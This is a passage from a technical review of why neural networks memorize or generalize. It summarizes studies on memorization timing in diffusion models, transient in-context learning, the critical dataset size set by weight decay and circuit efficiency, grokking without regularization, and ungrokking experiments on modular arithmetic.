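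In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained such networks on 128 to 32,768 photographs of faces, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels in greyscale. The main network had 4 million weights, and the batches contained up to 512 images. At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 images and compared their statistics with those of real faces outside the training set. They also counted copies, defined as generated images whose nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

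Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 steps at every dataset size. The network began producing copies of training images after about 300 steps per image in the dataset. With 1,024 training images, for example, it had produced no copies by 190,000 steps, but 47 per cent of the images it generated were copies by 1.62 million.

The two times are equal when 300D = 100,000, which gives a kinetic threshold of about 330 images.

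| Training images, D | Steps to generalize | Steps until copies appear (300D) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100,000 | 38,000 |
| 512 | 100,000 | 154,000 |
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 307,000 |
| 8,192 | 100,000 | 2.5 million |
| 32,768 | 100,000 | 9.8 million |

The threshold depends on the definition of memorizing. The training and test losses separated some time before copies appeared, and the time of separation also grew in proportion to D. Using that time as the memorization time would put the threshold at a larger dataset.

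Network size made little difference to the threshold. Bonnaire and colleagues compared networks with 1, 4 and 16 million weights and found that doubling the width halved both the generalization time and the memorization time, so the two times were still equal at about the same dataset size D. If limited capacity set the threshold, the threshold should have risen with the number of weights.

Longer training raises the dataset size needed to avoid copies. Under the 300-step rule, this size is about 1,000 images after three times the generalization time and about 2,700 after eight times. Bonnaire and colleagues observed the required size increasing with longer training, and they expect the increase to stop at a capacity threshold.

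### Whether repetition explains the delay

With a fixed batch size, a network trains on each image less often when the dataset is larger. Perhaps it needs to train on an image a certain number of times before it can copy it. The main results are consistent with this idea, because with batches of 512, a network trained for 300 steps for each image in the dataset trains on every image about 154,000 times, regardless of the dataset size D.

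Bonnaire and colleagues tested whether memorization happens after the network has seen each image a fixed number of times. They put the whole dataset into every batch, so that the network saw every image once per step. The memorization time still grew in proportion to the dataset size, D. At 300 steps per training image, a network trained on 128 images would see each one 38,400 times before copies appeared, and a network trained on 512 images would see each one 153,600 times. A fixed number of repetitions therefore cannot explain why memorization takes longer with more data.

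This test on faces covered only 128 to 512 images. A second test used up to 4,096 artificial examples, drawn from two overlapping clusters in eight dimensions, and a different, much smaller network. Each batch again contained the whole dataset. The generalization time stayed constant and the memorization time grew linearly with D. Replacing plain gradient descent with the Adam training algorithm shortened both times but did not change how they depended on D.

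However, the amount of training per image could still matter. The loss is an average, so each image contributes 1/D of the gradient in a full batch. With batches of 512, an image appears in fewer steps but has more influence when it does, so its average contribution is still 1/D. In both cases, 300D steps give each image the same total influence on the weights, regardless of D.

### Fast and slow eigenvalues

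Bonnaire and colleagues also derived the two times for a simplified network. Its first layer uses fixed random weights to turn an input with d components into m features. Training adjusts only the second layer, which combines the features to predict the noise added to the data. The training data come from a normal distribution, and the amount of noise is fixed.

As in linear regression, learning separates into independent directions, each with a time inversely proportional to an eigenvalue. Here the eigenvalues belong to the matrix that records how the features vary together over the noisy training data. When m is larger than D and both are much larger than d, there are three groups of eigenvalues:

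- About d large eigenvalues do not depend on D. Learning in these directions lowers both the training loss and the test loss, so the network generalizes.
- About D smaller eigenvalues depend on the dataset. Learning in these directions lowers the training loss but raises the test loss, so the network memorizes.
- The remaining eigenvalues belong to directions that affect neither loss.

The smallest eigenvalue in the second group is

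ν_min = s² + v²(1 − √(m/D))²,

where s and v depend on the noise level and on the function that computes the features. The memorization time is proportional to (m/d)/ν_min. If m is much larger than D, the eigenvalue is approximately v²m/D, and

memorization time ∝ D/(d v²).

The number of features cancels, so the memorization time is proportional to D. It also cancels from the generalization time, because the large eigenvalues are of order m/d. A larger network therefore has the same threshold. The threshold also stayed the same in the experiments with faces, although both times were shorter for larger networks.

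As D approaches m, the memorization time can grow faster than linearly with D. If s² is negligible, quadrupling D from m/16 to m/4 makes the time nine times as long. At D = m, the second term of ν_min vanishes, but s² keeps the time finite. The waiting time fitted to Markov chains, by contrast, diverges near K = 7,000.

### Lower loss against greater complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues take a more abstract approach, which does not refer to circuits or gradients. They treat training as if it were Bayesian inference, with the memorizing and generalizing solutions as two hypotheses. The network starts with a preference for the simpler hypothesis, and each training sequence adds evidence for the more accurate one. After t steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing is

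log odds = γ t^(1−a) ΔL − ΔC.

Here ΔL is the amount by which memorizing lowers the average loss on the training tasks, and ΔC is the additional complexity of memorizing. The constants γ and a describe how quickly the network takes in evidence. Since a network's loss typically falls as a power of training time, later sequences change it less than earlier ones. The exponent 1 − a, which is below 1, accounts for this.

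To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each solution as a computer program and compressed it, together with any data it needed. The memorizing program has to include all K tasks, so its compressed size C_mem grows with K, while the size C_gen of the generalizing program does not. They then set

ΔC = log 2 × (C_mem^b − C_gen^b),

where b is a third constant that they fitted to the networks. It allows for the possibility that a transformer's cost of implementing a program is not proportional to the program's length.

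At the start of training, the log odds equal −ΔC, so the formula favours the simpler generalizing solution. The crossover time is the point at which the log odds reach zero:

t* = [ΔC/(γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−a)).

As the number of tasks grows, ΔC rises because there is more to store, and ΔL falls because a large collection of tasks resembles the distribution it came from, so knowing the exact tasks helps less. The outer exponent magnifies both changes. If a = 0.5, doubling the ratio ΔC/ΔL quadruples the crossover time.

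How steeply the crossover time grows with K depends on the fitted constants and on how quickly ΔL shrinks. For example, if a and b were both 0.5, ΔL stayed constant, and the memorizing program's size grew in proportion to K, the crossover time would also grow roughly in proportion to K rather than faster.

### How well the formula fits transformers

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to the predictions of trained transformers, using 80 per cent of the combinations of task diversity and training time. They converted the log odds into a probability and used it to mix the predictions of the two ideal solutions. This mixture closely matched the networks' predictions, including those on the remaining 20 per cent. The fitted probability also correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with how close the networks were to each solution, in tasks with urns, linear regression and item-label pairs.

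A separate experiment on the urn task measured the crossover time, defined as the point at which the network's predictions were equally close to the memorizing and generalizing solutions. Training for 100,000 steps was enough for up to 128 urns, but the runs with 256 urns lasted 2 million steps and those with 512 lasted 10 million. The crossover time grew faster than linearly with the number of urns. Most of the measurements agreed with the formula, but in the last two, where the crossover took longest, the network switched to memorizing later than predicted.

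The learning rate complicates this test because it fell in proportion to 1/√t. Wurgaft and colleagues found that lowering the rate helped the network move towards memorizing, and they suggest that the late crossovers occurred because this effect faded. But a falling learning rate also makes each later step smaller, so some of the steep growth in the number of steps may come from the schedule.

The formula also cannot predict a kinetic threshold, because it does not include the time needed to learn the generalizing solution. It already favours that solution at t = 0, when the network is untrained and cannot implement either one. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply the formula only after an initial period, once a mixture of the two solutions describes the network reasonably well.

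Wider MLPs memorized up to a higher task diversity. The fitted b fell as width increased, which means that wider networks had a smaller penalty for complexity. Width caused no such shift in the face experiments because it changed both learning times equally.

### A similar trade-off from singular learning theory

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) reach a similar explanation with a different approach. They trained two-layer transformers on the regression task of Raventós and colleagues for 150,000 steps, once for each number of tasks. With up to 128 tasks, the networks ended close to the memorizing predictor, and with 362 or more they ended close to ridge regression. Between 16 and 128 tasks, they first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so their loss on new tasks fell and later rose.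 Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024) had already noticed this rise in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*.

The explanation uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights produce the same function. For a Bayesian learner that has seen n samples, the theory assigns each solution a score of approximately

nℓ + c log n,

and the learner prefers the solution with the lower score. Here ℓ is the solution's average loss and c is its local learning coefficient, which acts as an effective number of weights. Suppose that memorizing has a loss lower by Δℓ and a coefficient higher by Δc. The learner then prefers to generalize as long as

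n/log n < Δc/Δℓ.

If Δc/Δℓ is 1,000, the preference changes after about 9,100 samples. If the ratio is 2,000, it changes after about 19,800.

As in the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, a more complex solution needs a large enough advantage in loss, and that advantage accumulates with training. But here the evidence grows in proportion to n and the complexity penalty grows as log n, whereas in their formula the evidence grows more slowly than t and the penalty is fixed. The complexity measures also differ, because the local learning coefficient depends on how a particular network implements a solution.

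Carroll and colleagues estimated the coefficient by making small changes to the weights of trained networks and measuring how much the loss rose. For networks that memorized, the coefficient increased with K and passed the value for ridge regression at about the task diversity where transience began. The difference in loss between the two ideal predictors shrank, as the explanation requires. Above 32 tasks, the estimated coefficient levelled off, perhaps because the networks only partly matched the memorizing predictor. At high K, no network memorized, so they could not measure a coefficient for memorization. The evidence supports the direction of the trade-off but gives no numerical prediction of when a network will change.

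The score also implies that every network should eventually memorize, however large K is, but the networks trained on 362 or more tasks stayed near ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues could not determine why. The network may have lacked the capacity to memorize that many tasks, although 256 tasks consist of only 2,048 numbers and the network had 2.65 million weights. Training may have been too short. The network may also become harder to change late in training, when many weights in similar networks shrink to nearly zero. Or gradient descent may not follow the Bayesian rule.

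The time at which the loss on new tasks was lowest measures when each network began to turn towards memorizing. All the times in the table below fall within the first 50,000 steps, when the learning rate rose in proportion to the step number. The sum of the learning rates up to step t is therefore proportional to t².

| Tasks, K | Step with lowest loss on new tasks | Steps relative to K = 16 | Summed learning rate relative to K = 16 |
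|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 3,180 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 9,200 | 3.6 | 13 |
| 128 | 14,700 | 5.7 | 33 |
| 256 | 29,700 | 11.6 | 134 |

Between 16 and 256 tasks, the turning point grows slightly slower than linearly with the number of tasks K when measured in training steps (roughly K^0.9), but faster than linearly when measured in summed learning rate (about K^1.8). The growth is uneven. The network with 256 tasks had only partly moved back towards memorizing by the end of training.

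### Transience without a difference in loss

Transience in regression does not require weight decay, since Carroll and colleagues observed it without any. Memorizing gives a lower training loss in that setting, which is enough to drive the change. In Nguyen and Reddy's item-label task, both solutions can bring the loss close to zero, and their explanation of transience requires weight decay.

In their minimal model, w determines how strongly the label from the context affects the answer. Once the in-context circuit has formed, and with weight decay λ acting only on w, the loss is approximately

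loss ≈ c₃e^(−w) + (λ/2)w².

The quantity c₃ is the average of e^(−z), where z is the MLP's own logit in favour of the correct label. It starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as the MLP memorizes. The first term rewards a large w and the second penalizes it. They balance when

w e^w = c₃/λ.

As memorization reduces c₃, weight decay lowers w. The following values assume λ = 0.001. The last column gives the probability that the in-context circuit assigns to the correct label when it acts alone and attends fully to the right item.

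| c₃ | w | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 64% |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 52% |

The in-context circuit fades when c₃ falls to about the size of λ. This can take a very long time because the circuit also slows memorization. Its correct answers leave little loss, and the factor e^(−w) shrinks the MLP's gradient up to about 190-fold at w = 5.2. Without weight decay, w keeps growing slowly and the circuit never fades.

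Nguyen and Reddy tested this on the full one-layer transformer by varying the weight decay in its attention layer. They recorded when accuracy on new items fell to 90 per cent after reaching 99 per cent. Stronger weight decay made this drop happen earlier, and with very weak weight decay it did not happen before training ended. Some networks with strong weight decay never learned to use the context.

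A second test compared two losses, one on sequences of new items and one on familiar items with no copy in the context. While the in-context circuit dominates, the first loss is about e^(−w). In the second case, the circuit copies the label of some other item, which is wrong half the time and then costs about w, so the average loss is about w/2. The theory therefore predicts

loss without a copy ≈ −½ log(loss on new items).

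A corresponding relation, with the two losses exchanged, holds after the circuit has faded. The measured losses followed both relations closely.

These tests did not measure how the waiting time grows with K. In the minimal model, the MLP's slowdown depends only on c₃ and λ, so if a larger dataset stretched the MLP's whole learning curve by K^0.7, the waiting time would also grow as K^0.7. The effect of weight decay is harder to predict in larger transformers, because weight decay also acts on the weights that memorize.

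### Why the growth laws differ

| Study | Start of the measured time | End of the measured time | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnaire and colleagues | Start of training | First copies appear | Proportional to D |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Start of training | Equally close to both solutions | Faster than K |
| Carroll and colleagues | Start of training | Lowest loss on new tasks | Roughly K^0.9 in steps |
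| Raventós and colleagues | Start of training | Closest to ridge regression | K^0.47 |
| Gibson and colleagues | Induction head forms | Training loss falls below that of the ideal generalizing predictor | (K₂* − K)^(−2) |

Some of these differences come from measuring time from different starting points. The memorization time for faces doubles when D doubles if it is measured from the start of training. If it is measured from the moment the network generalizes, it is 300D − 100,000 steps, so doubling the dataset from 512 to 1,024 images makes it almost four times as long, from about 54,000 steps to 207,000. For much larger datasets, the 100,000 steps hardly matter, and both measures roughly double when D doubles.

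The results also depend on which point in the shift researchers measure. Carroll and colleagues and Raventós and colleagues record when a network starts shifting towards memorizing, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues record when it is halfway there. If the shift itself also takes longer with more tasks, the time to its halfway point will grow more steeply than the time to its start.

The regression experiments show that the exponent depends on more than the task and the end point. Carroll's and Raventós's groups used almost the same task and similar end points, but the exponents are about 0.9 and 0.47. Their networks, noise levels and learning-rate schedules differed, and any of these could have contributed to the gap.

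Other differences probably come from the task. In the urn task, the advantage of memorizing shrinks as K grows, which delays memorization by more than the time needed to store the extra urns. With faces, this advantage should shrink very little. Bonnaire and colleagues note that a model that exactly minimized the training loss would reproduce training images unless their number grew exponentially with the dimension of the data, which is 1,024 here. A larger dataset mainly reduces each image's share of the gradient, so the time before memorization grows linearly with dataset size. In the item-label task, neither solution has a lasting advantage in loss, so Nguyen and Reddy's model predicts that, without weight decay, a network that has learned to use the context will keep using it at any K.

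## The threshold set by the weight cost of each solution

Varma and colleagues derive the efficiency threshold, D_crit, by working out which of the two solutions weight decay favours at each dataset size.

### The argument for a critical dataset size

The argument rests on circuit efficiency. One circuit is more efficient than another if it needs less weight norm to produce equally large logits. The logits have to be equal because shrinking a circuit's weights always lowers its norm but also makes its answers less confident. The argument for D_crit then has five steps:

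1. The memorizing and generalizing circuits both fit the training data, so strengthening either one lowers the cross-entropy loss.
2. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the squared norm, so the total loss is lower when the more efficient circuit supplies most of the logits.
3. Each new example raises the norm needed for memorizing, because the network has one more answer to store. It does not raise the norm needed for the rule, which already gives the right answer.
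4. With only a few examples, storing the answers takes less norm than computing the rule.
5. As the dataset grows, the cost of memorizing therefore rises from below the cost of generalizing to above it. The two costs are equal at D_crit.

The third step follows from comparing a dataset with the same dataset plus one example. Any network that fits the larger dataset also fits the smaller one, so the smallest weight norm that fits the smaller one cannot be higher. If the network with that norm already answers the new example correctly, the smallest norm stays the same. Otherwise, fitting the new example requires a larger norm, which happens with nearly every new example if the network memorizes.

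Nanda and colleagues had already outlined the core of this argument. They suggested that the complexity of memorizing grows with the training set while the complexity of generalizing stays constant, so the two must cross. They also specified comparing the weights at the same training loss. Varma's group then measured the two complexities and predicted what happens near the crossing.

As an invented example, suppose that producing logits of a certain size requires 2 units of squared weight norm for each stored answer and 2,000 for the rule. The weight decay penalty is then (λ/2) × 2D for memorizing D examples and (λ/2) × 2,000 for generalizing. Setting the two equal cancels λ/2 and gives D_crit = 1,000.

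| Examples | Squared norm to memorize | Squared norm to generalize | Penalties at λ = 0.0001 | Penalties at λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 1 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 1 and 1 |
| 4,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0.4 and 0.1 | 4 and 1 |

Making weight decay ten times as strong multiplies both penalties by ten, so the threshold doesn't change. The stronger decay can still change how quickly the network moves to the solution with the smaller penalty.

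Stronger weight decay also makes the final logits smaller, so its strength cancels out of the threshold only if smaller logits reduce both weight costs by the same factor. If they cut the cost of a stored answer from 2 units to 1 but the cost of the rule only from 2,000 to 1,500, the threshold would rise from 1,000 examples to 1,500.

A task may also be too small to have a threshold. If the example above had only 400 possible problems, storing every answer would take 800 units, and the rule would never take fewer.

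### A simulation with two lookup tables

Varma and colleagues built a simulation without a neural network to check that these ingredients can produce grokking. It has two fixed lookup tables, which both give a logit of 1 to the correct answer for every training input. On test inputs, the generalizing table gives this logit to the correct answer and the memorizing table gives it to a wrong one. Training adjusts only the tables' strengths, w_G and w_M, which multiply their logits.

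Each table's strength is the product of two adjustable numbers. The first starts at zero, and its gradient is proportional to the second, so a table with a small second number is learned slowly. The second number starts at 1 for the memorizing table and 0.005 for the generalizing one.

The simulation also needs a rule for how much norm each strength costs. In a simple network with κ layers and no constant terms, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. Reaching strength w therefore takes w^(1/κ) times the norm needed for strength 1. If P_G and P_M are the norms at strength 1, the total is

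squared norm = P_G² w_G^(2/κ) + P_M² w_M^(2/κ).

The main run used P_G = 1, P_M = 2 and κ = 1.2. The memorizing table gained strength first, and training loss fell while test loss stayed high. The generalizing table began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then largely replaced the memorizing one, so test loss fell too.

The replacement happens because it lowers both the weight penalty and the cross-entropy loss. If the penalty is 0.005 times the squared norm, the total loss with only the memorizing table is lowest at a strength of about 6.7, where the squared norm is 96. With both tables available, the best strengths are about 7.2 for generalizing and 0.9 for memorizing, and the squared norm is only 31. The cross-entropy loss falls because the combined strength is higher.

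In two further runs, Varma's group removed one condition for grokking at a time. In the first, they raised P_G to 4, which made the generalizing table less efficient than the memorizing one, and test loss stayed high throughout. In the second, they restored P_G to 1 but let both tables learn equally fast. Test loss fell almost together with training loss, so there was no grokking. In this simulation, grokking therefore requires a generalizing solution that is both more efficient and slower to learn than the memorizing one.

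### One winner or a mixture

The value of κ determines whether the less efficient table keeps any strength. The two tables are interchangeable on the training data, so the cross-entropy loss depends only on w_G + w_M. The remaining problem is to divide a given total between w_G and w_M so that the norm is as small as possible.

Suppose that both tables have P = 1 and the total strength is 10. At κ = 1, giving all the strength to one table requires a squared norm of 10² = 100, while an equal split requires 5² + 5² = 50. At κ = 4, using one table requires √10 ≈ 3.2, while an equal split requires 2√5 ≈ 4.5. Splitting therefore lowers the squared norm at κ = 1 but raises it at κ = 4.

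The change occurs at κ = 2. At or above this value, the lowest loss gives all the strength to the most efficient table. Below it, both tables keep some strength, in the ratio

w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)^(2κ/(2−κ)).

At κ = 1.2 the exponent is 3. A memorizing table then has a ninth of the total strength if it needs twice the norm of the generalizing solution, and 43 per cent if it needs 10 per cent more norm. At κ = 1.8 the exponent is 18, and a memorizing table that needs 10 per cent more norm has only 15 per cent of the total strength. Weight decay changes the total strength but not the ratio between the two solutions' strengths.

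A real transformer has more than two layers of weights, which would suggest that only one circuit remains after training. But some networks trained near the threshold settle at middling test accuracy, as a mixture of circuits would. This may be because the circuits share weights, so their norms do not simply add up. Varma and colleagues do not claim that their theory predicts which outcome occurs.

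### Measuring the two costs

They measured efficiency in one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, so that those networks could only memorize. To get networks that only generalized, they trained on large datasets and checked that over 95 per cent of the size of the logits came from the rotation method. They varied the dataset size, weight decay and random seed, and recorded each network's weight norm and its logit for the correct answer.

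Among networks with similar logits, those that memorized needed a larger weight norm on larger datasets, while the norm of those that generalized did not depend on dataset size. These results match the third step of the argument.

The norms varied widely between seeds, especially among memorizing networks, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones. Among the generalizing networks, the variation hid the expected link between norm and logits, which appeared only in runs with the same seed and dataset size but different weight decay. Varma's group suggest that different seeds lead to different versions of the same solution. In modular addition, for instance, a network can implement the rule with different sets of rotation frequencies. Each run may therefore have its own threshold, and the group describe D_crit as "oversimplified".

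The measurements also leave the threshold somewhat uncertain. The generalizing networks were trained on large datasets, so their constant cost is extrapolated to small ones. With random labels, a + b and b + a have unrelated answers, so a network cannot reduce its weight norm by storing one answer for both. This probably matters little near the threshold, because storing one answer for both orders in a random set of 1,500 sums would reduce the number of stored answers by only about 6 per cent.

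*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) provides further evidence that, on larger datasets, the rule needs smaller weights than memorization does. In its networks trained with p = 97 and λ = 1, the squared norm fell from about 2,650 during memorization to about 270 after generalization. However, the weights of the memorizing networks were probably still shrinking, and with λ = 0.1 their squared norm was about 13,400, so these figures do not measure the smallest norm that memorization requires.

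### Does weight decay select the cheaper solution?

The second step assumes that training can find the solution with less norm. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved a related result for a broad class of training losses. With very weak weight decay of strength λ, the weights first follow nearly the same path as without it and fit the training data. After a time of order 1/λ, they drift toward lower norm through other settings that fit the data equally well.

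*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates this with a linear model that has three weights and one training example. All three inputs are 1 and the answer is 3, so any three weights that add up to 3 fit the example. The weights (4, 0, −1) fit it with a squared norm of 17. Weight decay then moves them to approximately (1, 1, 1), which have a squared norm of 3 and correspond to the rule for adding three numbers. If the true rule were to double the first number and add the second, it would fit the same example, but weight decay would still lead to (1, 1, 1). Lower norm therefore leads to generalization only when the true rule has a low norm.

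The theorem also does not cover modular addition with cross-entropy loss, because it requires the weights to stay bounded without weight decay. In classification, they can keep growing even after the network gets every training example right. In addition, the drift follows a connected set of solutions, so it may stop before it reaches the solution with the smallest weight norm overall.

Other penalties can play the same role as weight decay. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained networks on 40 per cent of the sums modulo 97. They replaced weight decay with a penalty on either the sum of the weights' absolute values (ℓ1) or the nuclear norm, which favours simpler weight matrices. Both penalties produced grokking, and with ℓ1 the ordinary weight norm rose even though the networks generalized. The relevant quantity is therefore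 the one that training penalizes, which need not be the squared norm. The theorem behind the lookup-table simulation also allows other norms.

By contrast, Nanda and colleagues found no grokking with an ℓ1 penalty. They used transformers and penalty strengths of 1, 10 and 100, whereas Notsawo and colleagues used simpler networks and emphasized weak penalties. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

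### Does its strength always cancel?

One early result seems to conflict with the claim that the strength of weight decay does not change D_crit. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 53, with about 840 examples, the networks never generalized at λ = 1 but did at λ = 5. They suggested that a small table can be memorized with small weights, so a network needs stronger weight decay to learn the rule instead. According to the argument for D_crit, stronger weight decay cannot change which solution needs smaller weights, but it can speed up the switch to generalizing, so the runs at λ = 1 may have ended too early.

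Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyzed a model in which the strength of weight decay clearly does matter. Each input contains one informative feature of small size ε and d features of pure noise. A linear classifier can fit some of the training labels by chance through the noise, which acts as memorization. Its weight on the informative feature is the product of two adjustable numbers. Training uses the squared error, and the informative feature's final contribution to the answer is

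θ = 1 − λ/(εq),

or zero if this is negative. Here q is the share of the label variation that the noise features cannot fit. With weak weight decay, q is about 1 − d/D, so the classifier learns the informative feature only if

D > d/(1 − λ/ε).

For d = 360 and ε = 0.01, this threshold is 360 examples without weight decay, 400 at λ = 0.001 and 720 at λ = 0.005. Grokking accordingly failed at λ = 0.001 in an experiment with 400 examples.

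Weight decay does not cancel here because the penalty on the informative feature is proportional to its contribution, while the penalty on the noise weights grows with the square of theirs. The cancellation in the original argument therefore depends on the form of the penalties. In addition, the noise features cannot fit all the labels when D exceeds d, so the choice is no longer between two perfect fits.

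Two other premises have less direct support. Varma and colleagues hypothesized that memorizing requires smaller weights than generalizing on very small datasets, and the main evidence is that networks can return to memorizing when training continues on a smaller dataset. They also assumed that no circuits lie between memorizing and generalizing. If a network could learn part of the rule with small weights and memorize only the exceptions, it could shift gradually from memorizing to generalizing as the dataset grows.

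### Grokking without weight decay

Power and colleagues used no weight decay in the run where generalization took close to a million steps, so an argument that needs weight decay cannot explain that result.

Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that training also has an implicit regularizing effect, which favours efficient circuits even without an explicit penalty. If the speed of the switch depends on the sum of this effect and weight decay, weakening weight decay would delay grokking without preventing it.

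Earlier theory makes this reply plausible. For a class of networks trained with cross-entropy loss, gradient descent keeps moving the weights after it fits the data, towards the solution with the largest margin between the correct logit and the others for a given weight norm. Such a solution is efficient in nearly the sense used in the argument for D_crit.

Experiments without weight decay have given mixed results. Nanda's group found that their transformers did not grok without some form of regularization, although dropout worked in place of weight decay. In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a forum discussion between Kaarel and Dmitry, Dmitry called the need for explicit regularization in modular addition a "persistent myth". Many of his networks generalized immediately without it, and he suggested that small starting weights act as implicit regularization. But he counts any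 sudden generalization as grokking, even if it comes before memorization, so these runs do not show that a network can generalize after memorizing without explicit regularization.

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that rounding errors can explain why some networks never recover. If the correct logit exceeds each of the others by a margin m, each wrong answer's term in the cross-entropy sum is e^(−m) times as large as the correct one. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding less than about 0.00000012 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. Once the margin exceeds about 16, the wrong answers' terms can therefore be lost to rounding, which makes both the computed loss and the gradient for the correct logit exactly zero.

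Prieto's group trained networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With larger training sets, the networks began to generalize, then stopped improving when the rounding errors began. Higher precision, which delays the errors until the margin reaches about 36, allowed more progress. When the training set contained 40 per cent of the sums, the errors appeared before test accuracy had improved. Smaller datasets are easier to fit, so the logits grow large sooner.

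To avoid the errors, they replaced the exponential in the loss with a function that grows much more slowly. For a logit x, it is x + 1 if x is positive and 1/(1 − x) if x is negative. With this change, the networks grokked on 40 per cent of the sums without any regularization. Their weight norm rose substantially, so grokking does not require the norm to fall. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) also reports grokking in networks held at a fixed weight norm.

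A circuit's efficiency depends on the weight norm it needs to produce logits of a given size. A rising norm therefore does not show that the generalizing circuit is inefficient, because the logits may be growing too. Implicit regularization may also be pushing gradient descent toward a more efficient solution, since rounding errors could stop it before it gets there. However, the theory about margins applies to ordinary cross-entropy loss and may not extend to the modified loss.

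Prieto and colleagues argue instead that weight decay works mainly by limiting how far the weights grow once the network has fitted its training data, since this growth makes the logits larger without changing any answer. When they modified the training algorithm to remove the part of each update that only scales the weights, one transformer reached 100 per cent test accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial phase of overfitting.

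*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) proposes that weight decay also helps the network change the features it has learned, because smaller weights make each update larger relative to the weights. These explanations account for the delay without comparing the weight costs of two circuits, but they do not by themselves predict a dataset size below which a network that has already generalized should return to memorizing.

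In Gning and Dohmatob's model, a weak informative feature can also cause grokking without weight decay. The classifier fits the noise quickly but needs a time of order 1/(εq) to learn the feature.

### Why learning speed should not matter

D_crit is based on the costs of finished solutions, which do not depend on how long the network took to find them. In the lookup-table simulation, the generalizing table's starting number was 200 times smaller in the run that grokked than in the run with equal speeds. Both runs have the same minimum, and the difference in speed affected only the delay before generalization.

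The kinetic threshold, by contrast, moves when one solution learns more slowly. Gibson and colleagues roughly doubled it by slowing the generalizing circuit.

On modular arithmetic, the two thresholds separate three outcomes when training runs long enough. If the dataset is smaller than D_crit, the network memorizes it and does not generalize. Between D_crit and the kinetic threshold, the network memorizes first and generalizes later. Above the kinetic threshold, it generalizes without a delay.

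Nanda and colleagues saw a similar pattern on addition modulo 113. Their networks did not generalize within 40,000 epochs when trained on 10 or 20 per cent of the sums, grokked on 30 to 50 per cent, and generalized immediately on 60 per cent or more. The boundary between failing to generalize and grokking is probably above D_crit here, because 20 per cent is about 2,550 sums, and Varma and colleagues estimate that D_crit is below 1,500.

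Learning speed can still affect the result if training does not reach the lowest total loss. In the simulation, whether this happens depends on κ. Below κ = 2, the total loss has a single minimum, so a network that memorizes first can still move smoothly to the better mixture. Above κ = 2, the first small step towards generalizing can raise the squared norm. At κ = 4, with P_M = 2, P_G = 1 and a total strength of 10, memorizing alone requires a squared norm of 12.6 and generalizing alone requires 3.2. But moving just 1 per cent of the strength to the generalizing table raises the squared norm from 12.6 to 12.9. The network could then keep the solution it learns first, even if that solution has a far larger squared norm.

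Real networks often generalize after memorizing, so such a barrier does not always prevent this. But a network's starting weights can affect the result even after long training. When Varma's group trained networks on small datasets, those that started from a generalizing solution ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights.

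## Ungrokking and semi-grokking as tests of the threshold

The argument for D_crit compares finished solutions, so one can test it by starting from a network that has already learned the rule. Varma and colleagues used the argument to predict ungrokking and semi-grokking, two behaviours that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported, and then looked for both.

### Shrinking the dataset of a network that generalizes

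In ungrokking, a network that generalizes goes back to memorizing after further training on a smaller dataset. If training continues on fewer than D_crit of the original examples, the rule the network learned still fits all of them, so fitting them doesn't require any change. But memorizing so few examples would take less weight norm than the rule does. Weight decay should therefore gradually shift strength from the generalizing circuit to the memorizing one, and accuracy on the removed examples should fall.

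Varma and colleagues made three predictions. Final test accuracy should drop sharply as the smaller dataset shrinks past D_crit. Removing examples should be enough to cause this drop, without adding any new ones. And the accuracy should not depend on the strength of weight decay, because that strength cancels out of the comparison between the two penalties.

To test this, they trained one-layer transformers on all 12,769 sums modulo 113, then continued training on only a subset, using the whole subset at every step. With large subsets, the networks still answered the removed sums correctly. With small ones, accuracy on the removed sums fell to nearly zero. The drop between these two outcomes was steep, and it occurred at almost the same subset size for different strengths of weight decay.

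A more detailed set of runs used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494, each about 25 per cent larger than the one before, with ten seeds per size. On the smallest subsets, the networks lost the rule while training accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. At intermediate sizes, they settled at middling test accuracy, with some ending near 70 per cent on 800 to 1,000 examples.

Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other tasks from modular arithmetic and permutations, training for 100,000 steps on the smaller dataset. In many cases, test accuracy fell below 100 per cent, often to nearly zero. For most tasks, the dataset size at which it fell did not depend on weight decay. The fixed number of steps could explain some of the exceptions, since networks change more slowly under weaker weight decay.

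The independence from weight decay is the most informative result, because stronger weight decay should do more damage if it simply eroded the rule whenever there were too few examples to maintain it. The position of the drop is weaker evidence, because the argument included no numerical prediction of D_crit.

### Ordinary catastrophic forgetting

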